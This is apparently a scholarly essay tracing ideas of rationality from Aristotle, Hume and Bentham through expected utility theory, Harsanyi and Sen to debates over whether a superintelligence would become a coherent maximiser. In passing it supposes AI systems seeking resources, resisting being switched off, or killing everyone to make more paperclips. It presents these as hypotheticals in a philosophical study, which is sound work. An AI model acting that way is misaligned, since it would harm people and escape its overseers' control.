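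If Aristotle thought that people never reason about their ends, he held much the same view as David Hume, who wrote in the eighteenth century that reason is the slave of the passions. Many scholars have tried to show that Aristotle meant something else. They point out that the Greek phrase usually translated as "means" literally refers to things "towards the end", which could cover more than tools and methods.

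Wiggins, in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1980), finds two ideas in the phrase. Something can help to bring about an end that is already settled, as a drug relieves pain, or it can be part of the end. If a woman wants a happy retirement, saving money is a means to it in the ordinary sense, but learning the piano might be part of what makes the retirement happy. When she decides to learn, she is partly working out what a happy retirement would be. On this reading, deliberation helps to specify ends as well as to achieve them.

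Aristotle writes that choices reveal a person's character better than actions do. Wiggins argues that this would be odd if people chose only methods, but makes sense if their choices also show what they think a good life consists of. A self-indulgent man's choices, for example, would reveal his mistaken idea of a good life. Wiggins also cites a sentence that he translates as describing deliberation about "that which conduces to the end, whereof practical wisdom is a true judgment". He takes this to show that working out the end is partly a task for the intellect. The sentence doesn't settle the matter, because "whereof" could refer to the end or to what conduces to it.

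Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, thinks that Aristotle meant it literally when he denied that we deliberate about ends. She argues that if deciding what counts as the end were one of the things "towards the end", there would be no distinction between the two, and Aristotle would have had no reason to keep repeating it. Defenders of the usual reading reply that a doctor takes healing for granted now but must once have deliberated about whether to become a doctor. Cammack answers that Aristotle insisted deliberation has to stop somewhere. She also notes that when he inquires into happiness, he writes of considering, examining, searching and defining, but never of deliberating.

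For Aristotle, people deliberate only about practical matters within their power. Cammack argues that their ultimate ends are not in their power, because these ends come from human nature, including its capacity for language and politics. People can't choose their ultimate ends, just as a patient can't choose to be healthy but can choose to take a walk for the sake of health. Cammack doesn't conclude that these ends are irrational, since people can still understand them and think about them.

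Jessica Moss takes a different view in *Virtue Makes the Goal Right* (2011). The title comes from a line in Book VI, which says that virtue makes the goal right and practical wisdom makes right the things towards it. Moss takes the line at face value. On her reading, a person's character, which belongs to the non-rational part of the soul, supplies the goal, and reasoning works out how to reach it. People learn what is good through experience and training, and the intellect has no separate insight into it. Critics reply that the line is less clear than it looks, and that this reading conflicts with Aristotle's argument that the human good lies in the use of reason. *Desire, Reason, and Intellect in Nicomachean Ethics 6* proposes a compromise, in which the intellect sees, without needing an argument, that a particular action is worth choosing for its own sake.

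Moss's reading gives the instrumental view of reason its best support, because on that reading reasoning has no part in setting the goal. The support is limited, though, because character can supply the wrong goal, and a person with the wrong goal is not practically wise however well they reason. On Cammack's reading, Russell's quotation is accurate about deliberation, but reason also bears on ends in ways other than deliberation. If Wiggins is right, the quotation is misleading even about deliberation. Russell can fairly claim Aristotle as an early source for the idea of means–ends reasoning, but not for the idea that intelligence consists of nothing else.

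### Whether the more rational are fit to rule

Aristotle also connected reason with power. *The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) argues that this connection still shapes people's fears about AI. In Book I of the *Politics*, Aristotle claims that some people are suited from birth to rule and others to obey. In his view, the rulers possess reason, and anyone who lacks it is "a slave by nature". He thought that men had more reason than women, that humans had more than other animals, and that those with less were better off under a master. Plato had already argued that philosophers should be kings, but he was proposing a new kind of state, whereas Aristotle was defending the hierarchy he lived in.

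According to Cave, this idea had less influence for most of the next two thousand years. Christians valued piety above intellect, and kings claimed to rule by inheritance or divine right. From the seventeenth century, Europeans used the idea again to justify conquest and slavery, and Francis Galton and the early intelligence testers later made it seem scientific.

Cave thinks this history helps explain why people expect intelligent machines to enslave them. If superior intellects are natural masters, the arrival of a superior machine would be bad for everyone else, and worst for those who have justified their own position by their intelligence. This could explain why, as the researcher Kate Crawford observed in 2016, the people who talked most loudly about the dangers of superintelligence were affluent white men.

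The explanation is plausible, but Cave offers little evidence for it beyond parallels in fiction and Crawford's remark. A survey could test it by measuring whether people who believe that the intelligent deserve to rule are also more afraid of AI. Even if they were, the fear might be justified. Russell argues that humans have power over other species because of their intelligence, so they may find it hard to keep power over machines more intelligent than themselves. By power he means the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of what others want or do. This argument doesn't imply that the machines would have a right to rule, and someone who rejected everything in the *Politics* could still accept it.

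Cave's paper contains a better objection to Russell's argument, which is that intelligence may explain less of human success than people in AI assume. In 2014 Russell, Stephen Hawking and two other scientists wrote that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence. Cave replies that this is false unless "intelligence" covers all human talents, and quotes the psychologist Ian Deary, who notes that intelligence tests don't measure creativity, leadership or charisma. Legg and Hutter's definition is broad enough to cover these, since charisma counts whenever it helps an agent achieve its goals. A system that was highly intelligent in their sense would be powerful in most situations, but we couldn't infer that kind of power from excellent results in reasoning tests alone.

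Aristotle would not have thought a merely clever machine fit to rule. His example of practical wisdom is the statesman Pericles, whom people admired because he could see what was good for humans in general.

### AI systems as artefacts and tools

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, applies a different part of Aristotle's philosophy to AI, his distinction between natural things and artefacts. Aristotle held that natural things have a source of change within them, so an acorn grows into an oak because of what it is. An artefact gets its purpose from the people who make and use it. A wooden bed burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed. Fourie regards AI systems as complicated artefacts whose makers and users impose ends on them through design, training and use.

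Fourie then explains instrumental goals through what Aristotle called hypothetical necessity. If there is to be a house, there must be bricks and beams, although nothing about bricks requires them to become a house. The coat example in *On the Motion of Animals* follows the same logic. Likewise, if people train a system to carry out long plans and then use it where resources are scarce, it may need to acquire resources, even if nobody asked it to. A system's ends can also conflict, because a developer may train it for one purpose while a company deploys it for another and a user wants a third.

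Other behaviour may arise by accident. Aristotle's example is a man who goes to market on other business and happens to meet someone who owes him money. Similarly, a user's request and a quirk of the training data might combine to produce behaviour nobody intended. Fourie concludes that people should manage instrumental goals rather than expect to eliminate them as they would a software bug.

"Necessity" is too strong a word for many of these goals. A house needs some kind of building material, but an agent may achieve its goal quite well without extra power, as Tarsney's analysis allows. Fourie suggests shortening the period over which systems plan. This change of design might remove some instrumental goals, because a system that has to finish its task within an hour has little use for a new power station.

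The comparison with a bed also has a limit. People can give a bed a new purpose just by using it differently, but a trained system might keep acting on its old objective after its makers had changed their minds. Even though its ends came from outside, there is no guarantee that anyone can change them.

Ober and Tasioulas (2024), in *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, return to the distinction between cleverness and practical wisdom. They argue that many people in AI have an impoverished idea of intelligence, one Aristotle would have recognised from the Sophists. These teachers trained Greek citizens to get whatever they wanted by the most effective means. On that idea, even a serial killer could be flawlessly intelligent. Ober and Tasioulas want a conception of intelligence that also includes evaluating goals and asking whether the means are morally acceptable. Their claim that humans can reason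 about ends as well as means puts them closer to Wiggins than to Moss.

They also deny that ethics has a single value to maximise. Knowledge, friendship, achievement, pleasure, justice and loyalty are all good, but no common scale ranks every combination of them. For example, a judge may have to balance mercy against deterrence, and several sentences might be equally reasonable. They criticise Russell for assuming that morality means satisfying people's preferences as fully as possible.

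These arguments are reasons to want more than cleverness from a machine, but they don't show that a machine with only cleverness would be safe or impossible to build. Russell worries about exactly the kind of system Ober and Tasioulas describe, one that is skilled at reaching its goals but unable to see that the goals are bad, though they call human extinction in a robot apocalypse a "rather far-fetched anxiety".

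They add that practical wisdom can't consist of applying rules mechanically, which is what they think an algorithm does. This is a strong objection to a program that follows a list of moral rules, but a weaker one to a system that has learned to judge cases from many examples. The computer still follows exact instructions, but these are for doing arithmetic, and nobody has written a rule for each moral judgement.

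Ober and Tasioulas propose developing AI systems as "intelligent tools" that help humans to live well. Aristotle imagined such tools in the *Politics*, where he wrote that if shuttles could weave by themselves, masters would have no need of slaves. Ober and Tasioulas treat Aristotle's defence of slavery as a warning against using beings with human-like intellectual abilities as mere instruments. Their proposal therefore depends on AI systems continuing to lack such abilities. They expect this to remain true for the foreseeable future, and they think developers should stop trying to build systems that have them.

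## How expected value and utilitarianism made rationality a matter of maximising

Aristotle gave no rule for weighing how good a result would be against how likely it is. The French theologians Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole gave one in 1662, in the last chapter of *Logic or the Art of Thinking*. They published the book anonymously, and the biography *Antoine Arnauld* suggests that the mathematician Blaise Pascal may have written the chapters on probability. Russell credits Arnauld with broadening Aristotle's account of means and ends to include uncertainty.

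### Weighing outcomes by their probability

Arnauld and Nicole complain that people think about how good or bad an outcome would be and forget how likely it is. They mention a princess who heard that a falling ceiling had crushed some people and never again entered a house until someone had inspected it. Other people are terrified of thunder, although lightning kills at most one person in two million. They argue that fear should be proportional to both the size and the probability of a harm, and hope to the size and probability of a benefit.

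They illustrate the rule with a game in which ten people each put in a crown and one of them wins the pot. A player has one chance in ten of gaining nine crowns and nine chances in ten of losing one:

(1/10 × 9) − (9/10 × 1) = 0

The game is therefore fair. But the organiser of a lottery usually keeps a tenth of the money, so the winner gains only eight crowns and each player loses a tenth of a crown on average.

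Arnauld and Nicole did not think this kind of reasoning served every end equally well. They finish the book by arguing that salvation is an infinite good, so the slightest help towards it is worth more than everything in the world. In their view, anyone who reasons exactly about other matters but ignores salvation misuses logic. But one chance in ten of an infinite good and one chance in a million both have infinite expected value, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer the better chance.

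### Bernoulli and the St Petersburg game

In a Latin paper of 1738, translated as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954), the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli argued that people should not value a gamble by its expected value, the average amount of money it would pay. He imagined a very poor man with a lottery ticket that has an equal chance of paying nothing or 20,000 ducats. Its expected value is 10,000 ducats, but Bernoulli thought the man would be wise to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be wise to buy it at that price. The odds are the same for both men, so the difference must come from what the money would do for them. Bernoulli called this *emolumentum*, or advantage, which his translator translated as "utility".

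His most famous example came from his cousin Nicolaus. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if that happens on the first toss, two if on the second, four if on the third, and so on, doubling each time. Each possible toss adds half a ducat to the game's expected value, and because the number of tosses has no limit, the expected value is infinite. A person who cared only about expected money would therefore give any sum to play. Yet Nicolaus thought that any reasonable person would gladly sell the chance for twenty ducats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* quotes the philosopher Ian Hacking's estimate that few of us would pay even $25.

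Bernoulli assumed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has. It follows that every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility. Suppose that Paul starts with nothing, and that each doubling after the first ducat is worth one unit to him:

| First heads | Probability | Prize in ducats | Probability × prize | Utility | Probability × utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
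| Toss 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Toss 3 | 1/8 | 4 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/4 |
| Toss 4 | 1/16 | 8 | 1/2 | 3 | 3/16 |
| Toss 5 | 1/32 | 16 | 1/2 | 4 | 1/8 |

The fourth column adds up to infinity if the table continues for ever, but the last column adds up to exactly 1. That is the utility of two ducats, so the game is worth two ducats to Paul. It would be worth about three ducats to him if he already had 10, about four if he had 100, and about six if he had 1,000.

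Bernoulli applied the same method to insurance. A merchant called Caius expects a cargo worth 10,000 roubles. Five in every hundred ships sink on the route, so the average loss is 500 roubles, but the insurer charges 800. By Bernoulli's calculation, Caius should buy the insurance if the rest of his fortune is less than 5,043 roubles and go without if it is more. The insurer should offer the policy only if he owns at least 14,243 roubles. Buying and selling the same policy can therefore both be rational, because the two parties differ in wealth.

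The solution to the coin game fails if the prizes grow fast enough. If they were 4 ducats, then 16, 256 and 65,536, each the square of the one before, their utilities on the scale above would be 2, 4, 8 and 16. Multiplied by its probability, each would contribute 1, and the expected utility would again be infinite. The mathematician Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that a game like this can be constructed for any utility function that has no upper limit. A maximiser can therefore avoid the problem only if there is a limit to how much it can value any outcome.

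Bernoulli's theory also applied to only one person at a time. He knew that a ducat might mean more to one man than many ducats to someone poorer, but he set such differences aside. Nicolaus read the paper and accepted the theory for a man judging his own prospects, but not for a third person who had to judge fairly between the players. Utilitarians would later need a way to make that kind of judgement.

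Lengwiler (2008) writes in *The Origins of Expected Utility Theory* that the earliest statements of the theory were the most powerful, and that economists took a surprisingly long time to see its potential.

### Hobbes and Hume on what reason can do

Support for the idea that reason cannot determine our ends came from philosophers who were less interested in gambling than Arnauld and Bernoulli, neither of whom tried to show it. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote that reason is "nothing but reckoning", by which he meant adding and subtracting the consequences of words. He thought people reason about politics and law the way they add up a bill.

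For Hobbes, "good" is a person's name for whatever he desires, and nothing is good in itself. To deliberate is to feel desire and aversion in turn as the good and bad consequences of an action come to mind. Deliberation ends when the person acts or gives up, and the last desire before the action is the will. Animals deliberate too. The best deliberator has "the greatest and surest prospect of consequences", which means he predicts best. Aristotle had denied that a clever villain deliberates well, but Hobbes's definition does not exclude him. Hobbes defines happiness in this life as continual success in getting what one desires, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. But he does not use probabilities or a common unit of value, so this is not yet a theory of maximising.

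David Hume went further in 1739, in a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* called *Of the influencing motives of the will*. Philosophers had long praised people for making their passions obey their reason. Hume argued that the two could never be in conflict:

1. Reasoning discovers either relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or causes and effects. Neither can move anyone who doesn't already want something. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts.
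2. Only an impulse in the opposite direction can resist a passion. Reason produces no impulses of its own, so it can't resist one.
3. A belief can be false because it represents the world. A passion represents nothing, any more than being thirsty or five feet tall does, so it can't contradict the truth.

Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". We can call a passion unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or if it leads us to choose means that won't work. Even then, the mistake is in the belief. He therefore wrote that a man could prefer the end of the whole world to a scratch on his finger without going against reason.

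Hume argued that when people seem to overrule a desire by reasoning, as they often do when they get up early to look after a child, one desire has defeated another. He thought some passions, such as kindness to children and the general desire for what is good, are so calm that we mistake them for reason. When a calm passion defeats a violent one, we call it strength of mind.

Hume's view of reason is the closest ancestor of the idea that intelligence sets no goals. If Hume is right, a being could reason perfectly and want only paperclips without making any error. Followers of Immanuel Kant reply that reason can set or rule out ends by itself. The orthogonality thesis could still hold if they are right, because it concerns only skill at planning and prediction.

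Hume did not treat rationality as maximising either. In the same passage he says that it is not contrary to reason for a man to prefer what he admits is his lesser good to his greater, a preference that someone maximising his own good could never have.

### Pleasure as the quantity to maximise

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), the English philosopher and legal reformer Jeremy Bentham founded utilitarianism on the claim that nature has put people under "two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure". Under his principle of utility, people should approve or disapprove of an action according to its tendency to increase or reduce the happiness of those it affects. He took the interest of a community to be the sum of its members' interests, so a good law adds more happiness than it takes away.

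Bentham listed seven features that determine the value of a pleasure or pain:

- intensity
- duration
- certainty
- nearness in time
- fecundity, the chance that more sensations of the same kind will follow
- purity, the chance that sensations of the opposite kind won't follow
- extent, the number of people it affects

To judge an action, someone should add up the pleasures and the pains it would cause everyone affected, and compare the two totals. Suppose a village is considering a firework display. It would please 300 people for an hour at an intensity of 2, which comes to 600. It would keep 40 people awake for three hours at an intensity of 4, which comes to 480. The pleasures exceed the pains by 120, so the village should hold the display. If the intensity of the pain were 6, the pains would come to 720 and the village should cancel it.

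Everything in this example is easy to measure except intensity, and Bentham offered no way to measure that. He observed that buyers of land consider how long they will own it, how certain they are to get it and how soon. But he admitted that they never consider how intense the pleasures it brings will be, because nobody can estimate that in advance. He did not expect people to work through the whole process before every decision, only to keep it in mind.

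John Stuart Mill, the next generation's leading utilitarian, objected that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. His test, as Gibbs (1986) describes it, is to ask people who know both physical pleasures and the pleasures of intellect, imagination and moral feeling which they prefer. Mill thought they would choose the second kind and would not give it up for any amount of purely physical pleasure, even though it brings more discontent. This is why he said it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied.

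Bentham's arithmetic can't accommodate this. If each good meal adds the same amount of pleasure, enough good meals must outweigh a life of poetry. A utility function could represent Mill's preference by counting each additional meal for less, so that the total never reached the value of the poetry. Some defenders of Mill think he needn't have ranked the higher pleasures above every quantity of the lower, and that quality could count alongside quantity. Either way, Mill changed the evidence for comparing pleasures from estimates of how much pleasure people feel to what people who have experienced both kinds would choose.

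The economist Francis Edgeworth returned to feeling and tried to make its study as exact as physics. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881) he treated the greatest happiness as the first principle of both ethics, where it meant everybody's happiness, and economics, where it meant the agent's own. He imagined a "hedonimeter", a perfect instrument "continually registering the height of pleasure" that a person feels. The area under the curve it drew between two times would be the quantity of happiness in that period. His unit was the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice. Total happiness was the number of people multiplied by the duration and degree of their enjoyment, added up over every moment.

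Nobody built a hedonimeter, and the unit assumes that one person's smallest noticeable increase in pleasure is equal to another's. Edgeworth inferred from this assumption that people with a greater capacity for pleasure should receive more resources, and he thought, without measurements to support it, that men and the upper classes had more of this capacity.

### Utility becomes an index of preference

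In an essay of 1926, *Truth and Probability*, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey showed how to assign numbers to a person's values without measuring any feelings. He started from an event that the person considers as likely as not and doesn't care about in itself, such as a fair coin landing heads. Suppose a woman would rather go on holiday to Rome than Paris, and to Paris than Bath. Ramsey's method works roughly like this:

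1. Give Rome a value of 1 and Bath a value of 0.
2. Offer her a choice between Paris and a coin toss that sends her to Rome on heads and Bath on tails. If she doesn't mind which she gets, Paris is halfway between the others and has a value of 0.5.
3. Offer her a bet that sends her to Rome if it rains tomorrow and to Bath if it doesn't. If she thinks this exactly as good as Paris, then she believes that there is a 50% chance of rain.

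Both her values and her beliefs come from her preferences among bets. Ramsey took care to separate this from the utilitarians' psychology. He assumed that people try to get what they want, which might be their own pleasure, other people's, or something else.

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern obtained a similar scale from gambles with known probabilities. They proved that an agent whose preferences meet certain axioms will choose as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. They wrote that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate".

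Von Neumann and Morgenstern reversed Bernoulli's order of explanation. Bernoulli considered a man with 100 ducats who stakes half of them on a fair coin toss. The bet reduces the value of his position to less than 87 ducats, because losing 50 ducats would harm him more than winning 50 would help him. Bernoulli concluded that the man ought to refuse. Von Neumann and Morgenstern start from the man's refusal and assign utilities that represent it. Those utilities would be the same whether he had little use for more money or disliked risk.

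So "utility" now has two meanings. For Bentham and Edgeworth it is an amount of good that someone feels, or whatever produces that good, while in modern decision theory it is an index of preference. In a note to a later edition, Bentham himself complained that "utility" did not point to pleasure and pain as clearly as "happiness" did, and that this had put people off the principle.

The new meaning combines Bernoulli's arithmetic with Hume's refusal to judge desires. It allows a machine that feels nothing to have a utility function, but it also makes maximising harder to test. In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) traces the idea that AI needs only to maximise reward back to *Homo economicus*, the imaginary person who always seeks as much wealth as possible. Mill helped introduce this character, but he used it only to predict the effects of pursuing wealth. Glukhov objects that real people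 don't fit the model, because the typical innovator can expect to gain almost nothing and many criminals would earn more over their lives by working honestly.

These cases count against the idea that people maximise wealth, but not against the idea that they maximise utility, since an innovator may value the work itself. Glukhov answers that once every motive goes into the reward, nobody can identify what people are maximising or how they would know they had maximised it. This is a serious problem for predicting behaviour, because a utility function predicts little until someone has found out what it contains, either from other choices or from the way a machine was built.

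In Russell's alternative to the standard model, part of the machine's job is to find this out. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Human Compatible* (2019), he says the closest precedent he can think of is the part of economics that studies how an employer can get useful work out of an employee who would rather be watching football.

### Why a paperclip maximiser is not a utilitarian

Utilitarians and expected utility maximisers both put outcomes on a single scale, judge actions by their outcomes, and look for the highest total. The resemblance ends there:

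| | Classical utilitarianism | Expected utility theory |
|---|---|---|
| What the numbers represent | Pleasure and pain | The agent's preferences |
| Whose good counts | Everyone's | Nobody's, unless the agent cares about it |
| Which final goals are acceptable | Only the greatest total happiness | Any goals that give coherent preferences |
| What it is a theory of | Morality | Instrumental rationality |

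Suppose an agent can make 1,000 paperclips by killing everyone, or 999 while everyone lives happily. If it cares only about the number of paperclips, it will choose the 1,000. A utilitarian would choose the 999, and would give up all the paperclips to save one life. Both could be perfect maximisers of expected utility, because a utility function can represent total happiness as well as the number of paperclips.

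People often confuse the two theories. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), the computer scientist Yorick Wilks discusses a *Wired* article about an imagined AI president of the United States. The article claimed that such a president would have to aim at the greatest good of the greatest number. Wilks replied that there was "no reason at all for that assumption", since programmers could just as well make it obey rules such as "thou shalt not steal". He also cited surveys in which people tended to prefer those who follow moral rules to those who calculate consequences. He accepted that rules would sometimes be insufficient. If a driverless car can't avoid hitting someone, a rule against killing doesn't determine which way it should turn.

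Wilks is right about the president, but a machine that obeys rules could still be an expected utility maximiser. Its designers could count "I have stolen something" as part of an outcome and give that outcome a very low utility. Expected utility theory allows this because it places no limits on what an outcome can include. Bentham, by contrast, would have counted the theft only for its effect on happiness.

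### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi found a way to get from expected utility to something that looks like utilitarianism. In 1955 he considered a person trying to rank options on behalf of a whole society, and made three assumptions:

- Each member of the society has preferences that meet the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The ranking made on society's behalf also meets them.
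- If every member is indifferent between two options, the social ranking is indifferent too.

He proved that the social ranking must then maximise a weighted sum of the members' utilities. A case with two people, Ann and Ben, shows why the utilities add up. Each has a utility of either 0 or 1. In the first gamble, a coin toss decides which of them gets 1, and the other gets 0. In the second, either both get 1 or both get 0. Ann's expected utility is 0.5 in both gambles, and so is Ben's, so neither minds which gamble takes place. By the third assumption, society must be indifferent as well. If W is the social value of each result, with Ann's utility written first:

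½W(1, 0) + ½W(0, 1) = ½W(1, 1) + ½W(0, 0)

If we set W(0, 0) to zero, then W(1, 1) = W(1, 0) + W(0, 1), so the value of both people doing well is the value of Ann doing well plus the value of Ben doing well.

The theorem doesn't fix the weights. The size of a person's utilities has no meaning by itself, so something else has to determine how Ann's scale compares with Ben's. Nicolaus Bernoulli had raised this problem about the impartial judge. Harsanyi thought that people can compare utilities by imagining themselves in someone else's position, with that person's tastes. He also argued that an impartial person would choose as if they had an equal chance of being anybody, which gives everyone equal weight.

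Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, objected in the 1970s that the result isn't really utilitarianism, because the numbers in the sum are indexes of preference and needn't measure how well anyone's life goes. Suppose that welfare can be measured, and that Ann and Ben both dislike risk so much that the utility in their choices is the square root of their welfare:

| | Ann's welfare | Ben's welfare | Total welfare | Total utility |
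|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal option | 36 | 36 | 72 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Unequal option | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 + 0 = 10 |

A utilitarian who adds up welfare would choose the unequal option, but the sum in Harsanyi's theorem, with equal weights, is higher for the equal one. His defenders can reply that the risks people take for something are the best measure of how much good it does them. If so, the two totals would agree, but this is a substantial claim about welfare that isn't part of the axioms.

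The theorem also gives no reason to expect a superintelligence to become a utilitarian. A paperclip maximiser meets the axioms but violates the third assumption, since it would prefer the option with more paperclips even if every human were indifferent between the two.

### Sen on rational fools

Sen also attacked the view that being rational means pursuing one's own interest. His essay *Rational Fools* (1977) begins with Edgeworth's first principle of economics, that self-interest alone moves every agent. Sen distinguished two ways people depart from this. If you help someone who is being tortured because the thought of it makes you ill, you are acting from sympathy, and helping will make you feel better. If the thought doesn't make you feel worse, but you help because you think torture is wrong, you are acting from commitment. Commitment can lead people to choose something they expect to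 leave them worse off, and Sen saw no reason to call that irrational.

He imagined two strangers guided only by self-interest. One asks the way to the railway station. The other points at the post office and asks him to post a letter on the way. The first agrees, intending to open the envelope and look for anything valuable.

Expected utility theory survives this criticism because it doesn't require agents to be selfish. A paperclip maximiser has no more concern for its own welfare than for anyone else's, and would let itself be melted down if that produced more paperclips. But Sen's second complaint does apply to it. He objected that economists use one ranking to represent a person's interests, welfare, actual choices and opinion of what they should do. A single ranking can't represent the wish to have different preferences, which a smoker has when he wants a cigarette but wishes he didn't.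 Sen suggested that people also rank their possible rankings, so that the smoker could place a non-smoker's preferences above the ones he acts on.

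## Whether a superintelligence must maximise expected utility to avoid being exploited

Sen doubted that one ranking could represent everything that motivates a person. But several AI researchers expect a superintelligence to end up with a single ranking, because an agent without one could keep losing things it wanted. Their argument combines von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem with a hypothetical series of bad trades.

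### The four axioms

The theorem is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, so a certain outcome counts as a lottery too. The axioms are:

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
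- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when A is likely enough, but not when C is likely enough.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, whatever C is. The same goes for any other odds.

By Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, an agent chooses like an expected utility maximiser if and only if it meets all four of their axioms. The survey *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) presents this as the classic example of a "coherence theorem", which derives utility maximisation from axioms about preferences.

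The theorem gives no reason to obey the axioms. Someone who would like an extra pound but would not accept any risk of death to get it, however small, violates continuity, and the proof does not show that they are mistaken.

### Money pumps

Philosophers often defend the axioms by describing what could happen to an agent that breaks them. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and 100 in cash.

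| Swap | Gives up | Receives | Cash left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | 99 |
| 2 | C | B | 98 |
| 3 | B | A | 97 |

The agent made every swap willingly, but it is back where it began and 3 poorer. Its trading partner can repeat the cycle until the agent runs out of money. This is called a money pump.

Another money pump works on an agent that violates independence. Suppose it prefers A to B, but prefers a coin toss between B and C to a coin toss between A and C. It has a ticket for the toss between A and C, and pays 1 to swap it for a ticket for the other toss. If the coin gives it C, it has wasted its money, because the old ticket would also have given it C. If the coin gives it B, it pays another 1 to swap B for A, which the old ticket would have given it for nothing.

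An agent that knew which offers were coming could avoid both losses by looking ahead and declining one of the trades. Defenders of the axioms have designed more elaborate money pumps for agents that look ahead.

### Why a superintelligence might lose its weaknesses

Omohundro argued in 2008 that a system's preferences will fit a utility function unless it has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources without benefit. He expected self-improving AI systems to find and repair these vulnerabilities. In his Arbital essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI has reason to make coherent decisions if it cares about not wasting the things it wants, whichever theory of decisions is popular with academics. For example, an agent that pays someone a cent to throw a switch, then another cent to throw it back, is doing badly by its own standards.

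The argument has three steps:

1. Any agent that does not behave like an expected utility maximiser will, in some situations, follow a dominated strategy. This is a strategy that is worse than an available alternative in some way the agent cares about, and better in none.
2. A sufficiently advanced agent will not follow dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, a sufficiently advanced agent will behave like an expected utility maximiser.

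An agent might come to behave like a maximiser without noticing its own weaknesses. Levine suggests that competition may favour agents that behave this way, because agents with circular preferences trade away their resources. Developers also train many AI agents to earn rewards through reinforcement learning. But Levine warns that a trained agent often does not adopt the reward as its own goal, especially in conditions unlike its training. Tarsney assumes expected utility maximisation in his theorems about power, but he is sceptical of the argument from exploitation.

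### Shah's objection that any behaviour maximises something

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that we learn very little from the conclusion, even if it is true. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* summarises his argument that, whatever an agent does, it could have a utility function that rates the history of what it actually did above every other history.

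Even the agent that lost 3 in the money pump could be a maximiser in this sense. Its utility function would give 1 to the history in which it makes those three swaps and pays for each, and 0 to every other history. A robot that twitched at random for an hour would also be a maximiser if its utility function gave 1 to exactly those twitches. Nobody would expect the robot to gather resources or resist being switched off, so utility maximisation alone doesn't imply that an agent will do either.

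Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts that this argument is technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherent preferences and the pursuit of goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that the pressure to be coherent acts on the preferences an agent already has. Suppose the agent in the money pump wants fruit, and A, B and C are an apple, a banana and a cherry. When it notices that it is losing money, it has a reason to change how it ranks the fruit, but no reason to start valuing the whole sequence of swaps and payments for its own sake.

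This is a good reply, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are about results in the world, such as which fruit it has. Someone has to establish that separately for each kind of AI system. Watching what the system does may not be enough, because the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of goals and beliefs, as Levine notes. A man who walks past a café might dislike coffee, or he might want some and think the café is closed.

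### Thornley's objection that preferences can have gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, argues in the 2023 post *There are no coherence theorems* that nobody has proved step 1. He reviews the theorems that people cite for it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments involve bets that guarantee a loss, but they only constrain an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

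Several readers disliked the title because they use "coherence theorem" more broadly, as Levine does. Thornley replied that they could use the term however they liked, but none of these theorems establishes step 1.

Thornley points out that an agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. One is indifference, as when someone is indifferent between two pots of $10 but will prefer either pot once it contains an extra dollar. The other is what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album might have no preference, and still have none if the egg came with a dollar. An agent with even one such gap violates completeness, so it can't be an expected utility maximiser. This is true even though the agent always ends up doing something when offered two options.

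Suppose A is the egg with a dollar, A-minus is the egg alone, and B is the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus, but has no preference between A and B or between A-minus and B.

1. The agent can have A or B. It takes B.
2. It can now keep B or exchange it for A-minus. It makes the exchange.

Neither choice goes against the agent's preferences, but it has ended up with the egg alone when it could have had the egg and a dollar. Thornley's solution is for the agent never to choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After turning down A, the agent can't take A-minus, so it keeps the album. It doesn't consider the album worse than A, so it has lost nothing by its own standards.

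Thornley proves that following this rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, assuming that the agent knows which offers are coming, can reason backwards from them, and has transitive strict preferences. Such an agent will turn down an option A only if a later option, D, is no worse than A. The rule forbids only options worse than A, so it allows the agent to choose D. The agent cannot prefer a forbidden option to D, because D would then be worse than A too.

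The rule needed one correction. If someone turns down £50 for a gamble with better prospects, loses, and is then offered £40, the original rule would forbid them to accept, since £40 is worse than £50. Thornley agreed that the rule should apply only if the agent has not learned the result of a gamble since turning down the better option.

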